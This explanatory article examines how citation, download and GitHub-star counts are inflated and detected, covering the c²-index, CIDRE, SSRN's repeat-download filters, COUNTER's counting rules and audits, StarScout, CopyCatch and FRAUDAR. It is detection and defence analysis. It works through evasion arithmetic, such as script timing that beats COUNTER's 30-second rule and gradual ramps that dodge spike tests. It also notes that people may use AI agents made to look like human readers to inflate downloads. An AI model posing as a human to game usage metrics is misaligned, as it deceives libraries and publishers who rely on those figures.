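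Ibrahim and colleagues proposed measuring bulk citation with the c²-index, the largest number n such that n papers each cite the author at least n times. The five suspicious authors scored between 23 and 45. In a random sample of 900 authors the highest score was 25, but some Nobel laureates score above 40, so the index alone doesn't separate the groups. The team therefore multiplied it by the share of the author's citations that come from those n papers. An author with a c²-index of 40 who gets 10% of their citations from those papers has an adjusted score of 4. No laureate had an adjusted score above 2, while four scientists from public scandals over citations, peer review or publishing scored above 5. Four notorious cases are too few for a strong test, and the team treats a high score only as a warning.

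The index would also miss small purchases. Fifty citations from five papers, like the ones the team bought, would give an author with no other bulk citations a c²-index of only 5.

Even when a paper has clearly been cited in bulk, the citations don't show who bought them. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes reworded copies of real papers, posted on several preprint servers under the names of non-existent authors. The researcher who seemed to benefit most had 91 citations to one conference paper, all but four from preprint servers. He denied any involvement and said he had reported the fakes himself. Grischa Liebel, who helped uncover the network, pointed out, as Labbé had in 2010, that someone could use the same method to frame a colleague.

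### When donors can be made to order

The fictional researcher's papers were on preprint servers, so the bought citations did not go to any journal and would not appear in the journal network that CIDRE examines.

Running the same test on individual authors would not solve the problem. CIDRE never treats a single citation as suspicious, so if 50 invented authors each cited a customer once, it would flag none of them. An honest doctoral student's first paper looks much the same, so a rule that flagged all new donors would produce many false positives. Penalties would also deter sellers less than they deter journals, which risk losing their impact factor, because a seller can abandon an invented author and make another.

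Other measures of concentration have the same weakness. Ioannidis and Maniadis (2023), in *Quantitative research assessment*, note that a handful of citing authors may supply more than 50% or even 80% of the citations in a citation farm. Measuring this concentration works when the citing authors are real people, because the same names recur. A seller who puts new names on every paper can make the sources look as varied as those of a popular scientist.

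Sellers leave traces because varying their work takes effort. In *Citation Farming on ResearchGate*, Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues (2026) collected 2,988 papers, starting from five accounts they suspected of providing citations, and found 240 groups of papers with identical reference lists. One author had received 224 of 436 citations from such groups. The same search in a network of almost 35,000 physics papers found 309 groups, or about 9 per thousand papers, compared with 80 per thousand in the ResearchGate sample. Most of the physics groups were small, and some were artefacts because that network omits references to papers outside it.

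The ResearchGate figure has a similar flaw. The software captured only about a quarter of the references and citations, so two lists that matched in the captured part may have differed in the rest. Erdoğan and colleagues also suspect that sellers include unrelated authors as camouflage, and they warn that appearing in a group does not prove involvement. Still, comparing reference lists requires no history of the donor, so it is better suited than CIDRE to invented authors. It would stop working if sellers started shuffling the lists.

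### Adding the purpose of each citation

Another approach classifies citations by purpose. Gupta, Udandarao and Bandi (2026), in *Trust-Aware Citation Cartel Ranking in Scholarly Knowledge Graphs*, combined citation purposes with network structure for 500,000 computer science papers and the 4.87 million citations among them. GPT-4.1-mini, a language model, assigned one of six purposes to 205,897 citations. They then trained SciBERT, a much smaller model built for scientific text, on these labels, which brought the total to 2.04 million labelled citations, or 42% of the network. Each purpose has a trust weight.

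| Purpose | Trust weight | Share of labelled citations |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a method, tool or dataset | 1.0 | 36.7% |
| Compares results | 0.7 | 4.0% |
| Supports a claim | 0.5 | 1.0% |
| Criticises or contrasts | 0.3 | 0.2% |
| Gives background | 0.2 | 57.2% |
| Perfunctory or ceremonial | 0.1 | 1.0% |

A standard algorithm then divided the papers into communities, which are groups that cite one another heavily. For each community, the team calculated six features:

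- density, the share of all possible internal citations that exist
- inflation, the number of internal citations divided by the number expected from how many citations the papers give and receive
- reciprocity, the share of internal citations that go both ways
- superficiality, the share of labelled internal citations that are background or perfunctory
- assortativity, the tendency of well-connected papers to link to other well-connected papers
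- PageRank drop, the average fall in the papers' PageRank (a score that rises when important papers cite a paper) once the trust weights apply.

The team converted each of the six features to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average community, and averaged them to get the Composite Cartel Index. The top community scored 1.86 and the second scored 0.44. The top community has 1,079 papers and 8,603 internal citations, 254 times the expected number. Of those citations that were labelled, 64.2% count as superficial.

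### What the ranking is worth

The ratio of 254 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the expected count is only about 34 citations among 1,079 papers. That count is so low because the formula doesn't account for subject and treats a paper on compilers as equally likely to cite one on face recognition or another on compilers. The actual count is eight internal citations per paper, which one might see in any narrow specialty. CIDRE does account for subject, by comparing journals with others in their field.

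Inflation also tends to be higher in small communities. Under the usual formula, it can't exceed the network's total citations divided by the community's internal citations. The second-ranked community, with 22,125 papers and 138,436 internal citations, has a ceiling of 35 and reached 29. The top community has a ceiling of 566 and reached 254. So the second community is more closed, and its inflation is lower because it is larger. Density also tends to be higher in small communities, since a paper's reference list doesn't grow with the size of its field.

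The purpose labels add little to the case against the top community. Its share of superficial citations is 64.2%, compared with 58.2% among all labelled citations, and the fourth-ranked community's share is lower, at 53.9%. Nearly all the "superficial" citations are background, a category that Gupta and colleagues define as substantively relevant.

The team had no known cartels to check the ranking against, so they scored simpler rankings by how closely they agreed with the index. This can show that the index differs from density or inflation alone, but not that it is better. A random order shared 60% of its top ten with the index, and density alone and reciprocity alone did no better. Chance would produce that much overlap only if the list were short. The 60% overlap in the top ten suggests about 17 communities, and the random order's 20% overlap in the top five suggests about 25, so reaching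 the top ten means very little.

In another check, the team deleted all the citations within the top five communities. About 94% of papers stayed connected in one large network, compared with more than 99.9% after deleting the same number of citations at random. But deleting all the citations within an honest research field would also disconnect papers, so the fair comparison would be with lower-ranked communities. The top five contain almost 59,000 papers, too many to audit by hand.

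The labels are not very reliable. SciBERT agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 77.5% of test citations, but nobody reports how often GPT-4.1-mini agreed with a human. SciBERT gave the same label to only 117 of the 253 test citations that GPT-4.1-mini labeled perfunctory. The team argues that such errors average out over thousands of citations. That is true of random errors, but a model that consistently mislabeled method citations as background in one specialty would make that whole specialty look superficial.

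Such mistakes are likely because the purposes were inferred largely from titles and abstracts, which rarely reveal why one paper cites another. In *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?*, Bezerra and Amancio (2026) tested eight language models on two standard collections of labelled citations. Every model did worse on both collections without the citing sentence. They conclude that software should not label purposes from titles and abstracts alone. Their models were fairly small, but a larger model would still lack the information in the citing sentence.

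### Reading the citing sentence

An earlier system, GLAD, did use citing sentences. In *Deep Graph Learning for Anomalous Citation Detection*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2022) trained it on 4,718 citations, of which they labelled 300 anomalous. About 97% of the citations GLAD flagged had that label, and it found 85% of the citations labelled anomalous. However, the labels came from reported cartels and from CIDRE's results, including the crystallographers' citations to SHELXL. The crystallographers cited the program because they had used it, which is a clear purpose for a citation. GLAD therefore scored well partly because it repeated what was probably a false positive.

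A more direct method is to check whether the cited paper supports the sentence that cites it. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent language models 1,453 citing sentences, each with a passage from the cited paper. When the models reasoned before answering, they scored between 0.92 and 0.99 out of 1 at recognising passages that offered no support at all. They were much worse at recognising subtle distortions, such as presenting a general finding as a narrow one (0.17 to 0.52). Performance in practice could be lower, because annotators wrote most of the faulty citations for the test and a real checker would also have to find the right passage.

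Padding a paper with irrelevant references creates the kind of mismatch that models detect best. Often no model is needed, because software can check whether the text mentions a reference at all. That check would have caught most of the reference lists in the five papers that Ibrahim's team paid for. A database could also use the check to give unmentioned references no weight, without deciding who bought them.

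The text around a citation can help separate a cartel from a close research field. Members of both cite each other heavily, but in an honest field most citing sentences should name a method, result or claim that the cited paper contains. A group whose citations repeatedly fail that check deserves a closer look, even if its citation network looks like that of a specialty.

The check is weaker when someone demands a relevant citation. A surgeon who writes that a case report follows the SCARE guideline may be telling the truth, and the sentence will pass. Sellers can also use a language model to write a plausible sentence around each reference. Investigators then need evidence from outside the paper, such as a receipt or the message in which Agha told a researcher to cite his guideline.

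## Repeated and bulk downloads at SSRN and under the COUNTER standard

Anyone can study citations, but the people who run a download server have better evidence about individual actions, because their logs link each download to an IP address and sometimes to an account. They can easily spot one person downloading a paper 50 times, but it is much harder to tell 50 readers from 50 friends who each download the paper once as a favour to its author.

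### How SSRN stopped counting repeats

SSRN, the Social Science Research Network, is an online repository of working papers, which researchers circulate before a journal publishes them. Each paper's web page shows its download count, and SSRN publishes top-ten lists for many fields.

SSRN's lists of most-downloaded papers changed how academics behaved. *The Gamification of Academia* (2023), an account from the team that built SSRN's software, describes an early experiment in which SSRN emailed authors whose papers were among the month's ten most downloaded in their field. Over the following days, authors logged in and uploaded all their papers. Many academics stopped handing out printed copies and sent links to SSRN instead, so that readers would add to their download counts. Some put their rankings on their CVs or asked SSRN to verify their figures for a tenure application. Michael Jensen,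 SSRN's co-founder, said more than once that some awful papers had reached the top.

SSRN began recording every PDF request in 2000 and soon found questionable patterns that were affecting the top-ten lists. According to *The Question of Data Integrity in Article-Level Metrics* (Gordon, Lin and colleagues, 2015), SSRN's software then checked each request as it arrived. SSRN delivered the paper but did not count the download if the same IP address had already downloaded that paper within the past two hours, or if the request came from a search engine.

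SSRN discounts the repeat download but still delivers the paper, so a mistake does little harm. Two colleagues whose university sends all its traffic through one IP address might download the same paper an hour apart. Both get the paper, and its author loses one download from the total. If SSRN had blocked the second request instead, the rule would have obstructed honest readers, and SSRN would probably have had to narrow it.

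The two-hour rule mainly removed accidental repeats. Anyone who waited two hours between downloads could still add 12 a day, or 360 in a 30-day month, from a single address.

In 2007 SSRN began putting IP addresses on a watch list if they had downloaded the same paper too many times, or too many papers in all. In 2010 it expanded the rules, borrowing from research on filtering email spam by senders' behaviour. Anyone whose request broke the rules saw a warning that SSRN had detected "potentially fraudulent activity". They could sign in, create an account or accept that the download would not count.

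Signing in helps the two colleagues because SSRN can then tell them apart. It also links the downloads of someone who is inflating a count to an account, and possibly to a name. But SSRN also offers people a new account, so a patient person could create several.

According to Gordon and colleagues, most of the suspicious activity stopped as soon as users realised that SSRN was watching. In some months SSRN excluded more downloads than it counted. The excluded downloads include downloads by search engines and accidental repeats, and SSRN acknowledges that it can't establish intent from these patterns, so the exclusions don't show that most downloads were fraudulent.

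The claim that inflation stopped also calls for some caution, because it comes from a paper that SSRN's own staff helped write, and SSRN could see only the activity that its rules caught. It could not have distinguished someone who switched to a different IP address from someone who gave up. *The Gamification of Academia* reports that in several cases academics tried harder as SSRN added obstacles. Some wrote scripts, and some had graduate students download their papers continuously.

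Both accounts could be right. A warning is likely to deter a professor who clicks a few extra times out of vanity, but someone prepared to write a script may treat it as a technical problem to solve. If graduate students join in from their own addresses, the inflation becomes coordinated, and a rule about repeat downloads from a single address no longer detects it.

### Authors who downloaded their own papers

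SSRN kept detailed records of downloads, including the repeated ones it once counted. Benjamin Edelman and Ian Larkin of Harvard Business School used these records to study which authors inflated their own counts, and when.

They combined a record of every SSRN download over seven years with CVs from a random sample of authors, according to the abstract of their 2009 working paper (reproduced in Sykuta 2009, *Economists More Ethical; US Researchers Not*). Larkin compared the situation to an unstaffed shop where authors could take what they liked for years while a hidden video camera recorded it all (Nobel 2013, *The Most Powerful Workplace Motivator*).

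To identify deceptive downloads, Edelman and Larkin looked for cases in which the same person appeared to download a paper repeatedly. They checked SSRN's older logs against rules that SSRN developed later. They then tested whether such downloads became more common at particular points in an author's career or a paper's life.

The two economists expected authors to cheat to advance their careers, perhaps just before a tenure decision or just after finishing a doctorate. Their colleague Max Bazerman, who studies ethics, bet that authors did it because they felt bad about being less popular than their peers. The data mostly supported Bazerman's explanation. Authors inflated their download counts more often when a colleague's paper was doing especially well, or when a new and very similar paper was attracting many downloads. They also did so more often when their own paper was close to entering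 or leaving a top-ten list.

That last result is the best evidence that many of these downloads were deliberate. A bad connection or an impatient reader can also cause repeat downloads, but there is no obvious reason for those to cluster when a paper ranks eleventh. Authors also did not need to download a paper to check its download count, because the paper's web page showed it.

Economic Logic's *Cheating with publication metrics on SSRN* (2009), a blog post on the working paper, makes the serious objection that a study relying on SSRN's imperfect rules finds only the manipulation that SSRN learned to detect. The post mentions lecturers who told their classes to download their work, emails to friends and family, and appeals to strangers on Facebook and the link-sharing site Fark. Sixty students who each download a paper once on their own phones would break none of SSRN's rules about repeats.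 Some of them may read it, so it isn't obvious how many of the 60 downloads are inflation.

The objection also applies to the comparisons between groups. Sykuta reports that suspicious downloads were more common for papers in finance, law and accounting than in economics, and less common for authors outside the United States. These differences may be real, but if finance professors clicked repeatedly from their office computers while economists asked their students to help, the economists would look more honest in the study than they were.

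The evidence on careers is weaker and less consistent. Economic Logic reports that suspicious downloads tended to rise one or two years before an author changed jobs, but not as a tenure decision approached. Sykuta likewise says that an author's position on the tenure track did not seem to matter. But the published version, *Social Comparisons and Deception Across Workplace Hierarchies* (Edelman and Larkin, 2015), found that higher-ranked people were more likely to inflate their counts, particularly if they had been very successful. Two experiments with hypothetical scenarios gave similar results.

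One possible explanation is that the later article concentrates on how people react when their peers outperform them. Senior academics could react more strongly to that without inflating their counts much more in general. Either way, rank would be a poor basis for suspicion. Ethical Systems' research summary *High-Status, Successful Employees More Likely to Use Deception* notes that the vast majority of full professors did not inflate their counts, even when they compared unfavorably with their peers.

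Economic Logic also criticised SSRN for updating its counts in real time, which made them "just too tempting". A live counter also lets someone try a few tricks and see straight away which downloads get through the filter. SSRN's warning had a similar drawback, since it discouraged casual offenders but showed determined ones that they had reached a limit. Publishing the counts in monthly batches would reveal less about how the filter works.

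### Cross-checks at PLOS

PLOS, a non-profit publisher of free-to-read journals, compares several signals for the same paper. Gordon and colleagues explain that PLOS's software learns the typical monthly activity for a group of articles and lists those far above it. The list for the month to 10 January 2014 includes a paper on the partial skeleton of an extinct relative of humans, which gained 34,315 page views, and the famous essay *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, which gained 14,252. Honest interest could easily explain both increases.

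PLOS then checks whether an article's usage signals move together. Page views usually rise and fall with PDF downloads, and PLOS can also look at use of the copy in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. If one signal jumps and the others do not, staff look for the cause.

Page views of an article in *PLOS Medicine* rose sharply three years after publication. PLOS traced the surge to a post about the article on Nature Blogs by using referral records, which show the site a visitor came from. An automatic rule that deleted unexplained surges would have removed these genuine visits.

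A script that requests a PDF 500 times without opening the article's page would leave an obvious mismatch between downloads and page views, but someone inflating the count could easily avoid this by having the script open the page first. Matching activity at PubMed Central, or a real blog post, is harder to produce. A second signal is therefore most useful when a different organisation controls it and the inflator would have to fake it separately.

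If 500 people arrive from a forum where the author asked for downloads, referral records show where they came from, but PLOS still has to decide whether to count their downloads. PLOS treats repeated requests from a single IP address as artificial, whether a person or a machine made them, and removes them. Gordon and colleagues also concede that the thresholds for unusual activity were fixed and based on past patterns, which is a problem when people's online habits keep changing.

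### What one person can add under COUNTER's rules

Download counts from different sites are comparable only if the sites count the same way. A commenter on Economic Logic's post, who ran an archive in the economics network RePEc, said RePEc's figures for his archive differed from his own by a factor of about 100. RePEc counted only downloads that passed through its own services and filtered repeats more strictly.

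COUNTER, a non-profit organisation, has maintained a common standard for publishers since 2002. Librarians use the resulting reports to judge whether a subscription is worth its price, which gives publishers a reason to prefer high numbers. The rules therefore have to prevent overcounting by publishers as well as odd behaviour by readers. COUNTER (2026) published the current version of its code of practice, Release 5.1.1, on 30 June.

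The code distinguishes total requests from unique requests. A request means that someone obtained the full text of an item, such as an article. For total requests, two clicks on the same link by the same user within 30 seconds count as one. Clicks at 10:01:00 and 10:01:29 make one request, while clicks at 10:01:00 and 10:01:35 make two. When two clicks fall within the window, the publisher keeps only the later one and compares it with the next click.

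As a result, a script that clicked every 29 seconds all day would add only one request, because each click would cancel the one before it, while a script that clicked every 31 seconds would add 2,787. COUNTER designed the rule for people who click again because a page is slow to load, and it offers almost no protection against someone who knows the rule.

Unique requests are much harder to inflate because an article gets only one per user session, however many times the user opens it. Many platforms do not track sessions, so the code lets them treat each user's activity within a clock hour as one session. Opening an article at 13:05 and again at 13:55 therefore adds one unique request, while opening it at 13:55 and 14:05 adds two.

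One identity can therefore add at most 24 unique requests for an article in a day. The table compares this with the other limits, assuming no further filtering.

| Rule | Most that one identity can add to a paper's count in a day | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| SSRN's two-hour rule | 12 | One download every two hours |
| COUNTER, total requests | 2,787 | One click every 31 seconds |
| COUNTER, unique requests with hourly slices | 24 | One click in each hour |

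To add 500 unique requests in a day, an inflator would need 21 identities. Over a week, three would be enough, since each could add 168. But three identities that open the same article every hour, day and night, are easy to notice. To make each identity look like an ordinary reader who downloads the article once, the inflator would need 500.

The cost of an identity depends on how the platform recognises its users. COUNTER lists four methods, from least to most reliable:

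1. the IP address together with the user agent, a line of text in which the browser identifies itself
2. a session cookie, a small file that the browser keeps for one visit
3. a user cookie, which lasts longer
4. the username of someone who has signed in.

A program can send any user agent. Under the weakest method, ten different user agents on one computer would count as ten users and could add 240 unique requests a day. Deleting a cookie takes a moment. Of the four, only a username requires an account, and the protection it gives depends on how hard accounts are to create.

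The weakest method can also undercount. Students in a computer room may share an IP address and use identical browsers, so if two of them open the same article in the same hour, the platform counts only one unique request.

The ceiling of 24 does not apply on platforms that track real sessions, because the code does not limit how many sessions a person may start. COUNTER cites statistical studies in which hourly slices gave unique counts within 1–2% of those from real sessions, so the choice of method should matter little for ordinary readers. But hourly slices would better limit the count from someone who deliberately starts a new session every minute.

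### Bulk downloads and sudden spikes

A single user can also download many different papers. Some research tools collect full texts automatically, and COUNTER excludes downloads that happen without direct action by the user. With products such as RightFind and PubHive, publishers may count an article only when the user opens it. If such a tool fetched 60 articles overnight and the researcher opened three the next morning, the publisher would report three.

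Researchers also download articles in bulk to analyse them by computer, which librarians call text and data mining. They usually need the publisher's agreement, and the publisher can give them a separate account or access point. The publisher then reports their downloads in a separate category and leaves them out of the standard reports. If someone harvests articles without permission, the publisher has to treat the downloads as robot traffic and exclude them.

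For surges that these rules do not explain, COUNTER suggests a simple test. A month is unusual if a library's use is at least 100 above three times its average for the previous 12 months. A library that averages 200 uses a month reaches that level at

3 × 200 + 100 = 700.

The added 100 keeps small libraries from triggering the test constantly. For a library that averages five uses a month, it raises the threshold from 15, which a single class assignment could produce, to 115.

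COUNTER intends a flag to prompt a person to look more closely, not to cut off access automatically, because high use is often genuine. This caution also makes sense statistically, because the test compares a library's use with its own past use and so doesn't allow for the start of term or a newly popular subject.

It also misses gradual change. Suppose the library's real use stays at 200 a month while someone adds 20 uses in the first month, 40 in the second and so on, up to 240 in the twelfth. Reported use rises from 220 to 440 without coming near the threshold. It averages 330 for the year, so the following month would have to reach 1,090 to be flagged.

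A less patient inflator could do even better by raising reported use in two jumps. If reported use rose from 200 to 650 a month and stayed there for a year, no month would be flagged, and the threshold for the next year would start at 2,050 because the inflated months would be the new baseline. Reported use could then rise to 2,000 a month, ten times the real figure, without being flagged. CIDRE could similarly come to classify citations traded for years as normal.

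The test also measures a library's total use, not the use of single papers. A large university might average 20,000 uses a month, which puts its threshold at 60,100. Someone could add 500 downloads of one article from that campus and barely change the total. PLOS's method, which compares each article with similar ones, is much more likely to detect them.

### Audits with known clicks

COUNTER requires an independent audit every year. For one calendar month, auditors search, click and download on accounts that nobody else may use, and record what they do. COUNTER calls this seeding. The auditors then obtain the publisher's reports for those accounts and compare them with their own record, which serves as the ground truth.

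To test the 30-second rule, an auditor requests items in 30 pairs of clicks. In 15 pairs the second click comes within 30 seconds, so each pair should count as one total request. In the other 15 the gap is longer, so each pair should count as two. A correct report therefore shows 45 total requests and 30 unique ones.

The publisher passes if each figure is no more than 8% below or 3% above the auditor's. For total requests, anything from 42 to 46 is acceptable. A platform that ignored the 30-second rule would report 60, and one that merged all the pairs would report 30, so both would fail. The tighter limit on overcounting makes sense because publishers benefit from high numbers. If the auditor finds a problem, the publisher normally has three months to fix it.

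A COUNTER audit gives stronger evidence about a filter than SSRN had about its own. SSRN knew how many downloads it had excluded, but not how many of those were dishonest or how many dishonest downloads it had missed. COUNTER's auditors know whether each click should be counted, so they can measure both how many clicks were wrongly counted and how many were wrongly excluded.

These audit tests check only whether a publisher applies the counting rules properly. The auditor isn't reading the articles, yet a correct report counts 45 of the auditor's requests as genuine use. Only the 15 surplus clicks resemble inflation. To find out whether a publisher could detect an organised group, auditors would need to set up many accounts that download the same article and otherwise behave normally. A company that trains a chatbot on user ratings could run a similar test with planted ratings.

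### When an AI agent opens the paper

COUNTER's older rules are based on a distinction between human readers and robot crawlers. Publishers must exclude traditional crawlers, and COUNTER keeps a list of the user agents that many of them send, which it updates one to four times a year. Publishers can use the list to identify crawlers that send their real user agent, but not those that send an ordinary browser's. Publishers must also exclude any other crawlers they can identify, and commercial security software often helps them do so.

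AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal, have made the distinction less clear. For example, a doctor might ask an AI tool whether a drug is safe during pregnancy, and the tool might check 40 papers and use three of them in its answer. The doctor started the search but did not choose the papers and may never read one. Counting 40 ordinary downloads would exaggerate the doctor's interest, but if none were counted, the library might conclude that nobody had any use for the journals.

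COUNTER's April 2026 guidance, *Generative and Agentic AI usage metrics*, puts such activity in its own category, "Agent", alongside "Regular" for typical human use and the category for text and data mining. Only material that the AI system selects for its final answer counts, so the doctor's question would add three papers to the AI figures, but not the other 37.

AI tools usually work with passages of 100 to 300 words instead of whole articles. If a tool uses seven passages from one article, the publisher reports seven total AI requests and one unique AI request. If the platform divided its articles into passages half as long, the total could roughly double even though the tool used the same text. The unique figure would still be one, so it is the safer number for a library to rely on.

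The guidance also bars publishers from inflating the new counts with automatic AI summaries, which many platforms can display beside every article. If no user asked for the summary, the publisher may not count it as an AI response or add it to the human figures. A user who clicks a button to read a stored summary counts as an ordinary user looking at information about the article.

Libraries have good reason to want AI and human use counted separately. In a consultation whose results COUNTER (2026) published in March, 97.5% of respondents supported the new category, and one use they gave for the new figures was to keep AI activity from distorting the human ones. But the category is optional for publishers, appears only in reports where a library asks for it, and falls outside the formal audits, so auditors don't have to use test questions to check that the use of three papers is counted as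 three.

Non-human activity remains difficult to define. The *Internet Robots and Crawlers* section of COUNTER's code describes activity "not initiated by human users" as the work of autonomous systems "without immediate human oversight or control". The code requires publishers to exclude traditional crawlers but only recommends excluding this wider group. COUNTER says technology and people's habits are changing too quickly for a firm rule.

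The doctor's question clearly came from a human. But suppose the doctor instead tells an agent to look for new studies every morning, reads its summaries for a week and then forgets about it. Six months later, the agent is still opening papers. A human started this activity, but nobody is overseeing it, and no one could say on which day it stopped being human use.

Even with a perfect definition, publishers would have to recognise the agents. That is easy when the AI tool is built into the publisher's own site, the main case the guidance covers, because the publisher can see which passages the tool used. An outside agent that works through the doctor's browser may use the doctor's IP address, cookies and username, so its requests could look just like the doctor's own in the server log.

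Respondents to the consultation asked for a very precise definition of agent use, and in March COUNTER was still examining how platforms could classify agents reliably. The April guidance defines the category as content "accessed by an AI system", which publishers can apply once they have identified an agent. Someone who uses agents to inflate a download count has an incentive to make them look like people, and downloads by agents that pass as people will be included in the "Regular" figures.

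## Fake GitHub stars and accounts that act together

Programmers publish software on GitHub, where each project has its own page, called a repository. Anyone with an account can star a project to endorse or bookmark it. Stars are more like thumbs-up ratings than citations or downloads are, because a star takes one click and may come from an account with no real name. Stars are also easier to study than downloads, because the public record of GitHub activity shows which account starred which project and when.

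Merchants sell stars openly. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) lists sellers who charged between $0.10 and about $2 a star in July 2024, usually with a minimum order of 50 or 100. Some promised delivery within hours. Programmers also swap stars on exchange sites, and at least one project has offered gifts for them. Buyers may want to impress developers, who often choose software by its stars, or investors, who may read stars as a sign that a product is becoming popular.

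### Six million suspected fake stars

Hao He's team built StarScout, a detector of fake GitHub stars. The latest version of their study, published in April 2026, covers 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024. StarScout looks for two signs that stars were sold.

StarScout looks for two signs of fake GitHub stars. The first is a nearly empty account, which starred a single project, did at most one other thing there on the same day, and was never active on GitHub again. The second is lockstep behaviour, in which many accounts act on the same items at nearly the same times. To find it, StarScout searches for groups of at least 50 accounts and ten projects, where each project received stars from at least 25 of those accounts within some 30-day period.

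The search found about six million suspected fake stars, 4.93 million from accounts acting in lockstep and 1.06 million from nearly empty accounts. Many went to famous projects that had no need to buy them. Hao He and colleagues infer that sellers' accounts star these projects to look like honest users.

The team therefore kept a project only if, in at least one month, it gained more than 50 suspected fake stars and these made up over half of its new stars, and if suspected fakes exceeded 10% of all its stars. That left 18,617 projects, 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars, about 1.2% of all stars. At the July 2024 peak, about one in six of the projects that gained at least 50 stars that month had a suspected fake-star campaign.

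Ibrahim's team bought citations to get ground truth, but He and colleagues didn't want to fund the sellers. They instead tested StarScout on a malware campaign that security researchers had already exposed, and it detected 81% of the campaign's 847 projects and 76% of its 15,672 accounts. Those figures describe one network, so a seller who works differently might be much harder to detect.

To estimate how often StarScout is right, the team checked which projects and accounts had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025. About 90% of the flagged projects were gone, compared with 5% of a random sample. For accounts, the figures were 57% and 3.5%. This is good evidence that StarScout finds projects that GitHub or their owners wanted removed, but it doesn't prove that the stars were fake, because GitHub removes malware whether or not anyone bought stars for it. The deletions are much weaker evidence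 about the 1,783 flagged projects that survived, where a mistaken flag would matter most.

Most of the deleted projects had names that suggested pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats, and the team infers that they were probably disguised malware. Of the surviving projects that the team reviewed by hand, 23% were spam or phishing. AI projects were the next largest group at 17%, and many of them were code for academic papers or start-ups' products.

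Fake stars seem to do little for an honest project. A 1% rise in fake stars was associated with a 0.07% rise in real ones the next month, about a fifth of the effect of real stars, and the association turned negative after two months. This doesn't prove that buying stars backfires, because projects that buy them may be worse to begin with. But *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) also reports experiments in which stars did not change adoption.

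Malware authors need only a few victims, and they continue to use fake stars. *Fake GitHub Stars and AI Videos Mask a Crypto Clipper* (Mascellino, June 2026) describes cryptocurrency-stealing malware that hid behind fake stars and AI-narrated videos. *Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд* (Antipov, December 2026) reports a flood of malicious repositories aimed at gamers on GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A new one appeared every 30 seconds, and the deception included hundreds of thousands of stars.

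### Eight accounts, none of them odd

In this invented example, eight accounts each star four projects in March. X, Y and Z are famous, with 20,000 stars each. P, Q and R are obscure and have only the stars shown. The numbers shown are days of the month.

| Account | X | Y | Z | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | – | – | 9 | 17 | 24 |
| B | – | 20 | – | 9 | 18 | 24 |
| C | – | – | 13 | 10 | 17 | 25 |
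| D | 28 | – | – | 9 | 17 | 25 |
| E | 4 | 11 | 26 | 2 | – | – |
| F | 19 | 6 | 14 | – | 5 | – |
| G | 8 | 27 | 1 | – | – | 12 |
| H | 22 | 15 | 7 | 30 | – | – |

Accounts A, B, C and D all starred P within two days, then did the same with Q and with R. Accounts E to H also have three projects in common, but they starred those three famous projects on scattered days. No row looks strange by itself, and a limit on how many stars an account may give would catch none of these accounts.

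### CopyCatch looks for shared dates

StarScout finds lockstep behaviour with *CopyCatch*, an algorithm that Facebook used against fake Likes on its pages. Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013) define a suspicious group as at least n accounts and m pages, where each account Liked at least a set share of the pages at about the same time as the others. Each page has its own time window, so a seller can't avoid detection by serving one customer a week. In the example, the windows are 9–10 March for page P, 17–18 March for Q and 24–25 March for R.

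Checking every possible group would take far too long, so CopyCatch searches outwards from randomly chosen clicks:

1. Take one click, such as A's star for P on 9 March, and find the accounts that starred P at about that time. Here they are A, B, C and D.
2. Find other projects that these accounts starred close together, which adds Q and R.
3. Move each window to fit the accounts' dates better, and drop accounts that no longer match enough of the projects.
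4. Repeat until the group stops changing or a fixed number of rounds has passed. Keep it if it is large enough.

A search that starts from E's star for X on 4 March finds no group, because only A starred X around that date and the two accounts have no other project in common on similar dates.

Beutel and colleagues calculated how much these rules would limit a seller who fills each order with as many accounts as possible. With limits of 20 accounts, five pages and one week (Facebook keeps its real limits secret), a seller with 1,000 accounts could use all of them on the first four pages. After that, only 19 could Like each new page in the same week. For 100 pages, the total would be 5,824 Likes, compared with 100,000 without the rules. A different arrangement of accounts might produce more Likes, but finding the best one was still an open problem in mathematics in 2013.

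At Facebook, the team investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that CopyCatch had caught, and all 22 involved deceit. With so small a sample, the true share of mistakes could be as high as about 13%. Only five of the groups consisted of fake accounts. Thirteen came from malicious browser extensions that clicked Like from real people's accounts, so the owner of a correctly flagged account could be a victim. Facebook removed some of the Likes that the caught accounts had made in the past month and blocked those accounts from Liking pages for a month.

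### FRAUDAR looks for density

FRAUDAR, an algorithm first published in 2016, ignores dates and looks for a group of accounts and items with unusually many links between them. Hooi, Shin and colleagues (2017), in *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage*, give its measure of density for a set S of accounts and items:

g(S) = f(S) / |S|.

Here |S| is the number of accounts and items in the set, and f(S) is the total weight of the links between them. An investigator can also add a score for how suspicious each account or item looks by itself. The recommended weight of a link to item j is

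1 / log(d_j + 5),

where d_j is the number of links that j has from everyone. A star for a famous project with 20,000 stars weighs 0.10. A star for P, which has six, weighs 0.42, and a star for Q or R, which have five each, weighs 0.43.

FRAUDAR starts with every account and item, then repeatedly removes the one with the least link weight to those remaining until none are left. It returns the densest set that remained at any step. CIDRE prunes in a similar way but stops at a fixed threshold.

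Suppose FRAUDAR has already removed everything outside the table. The 14 accounts and projects that remain have a density of 0.60. FRAUDAR next removes the famous projects and accounts E to H, one at a time, which raises the density to 0.73. That leaves A to D and P, Q and R. Removing any of these seven would lower the density, so FRAUDAR returns them.

Without weights, every star would count as 1. The whole table would then have a density of 32/14, or 2.29, and the suspicious group only 12/7, or 1.71, so FRAUDAR would return all eight accounts, including the honest ones.

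Camouflage doesn't lower the group's density either. If A starred another 100 famous projects, none of those stars would fall inside the group, and the weights inside it would stay the same because they depend on how many stars each project has. Basing the weights on how many stars each account gives would let A make all its stars look less suspicious by giving more.

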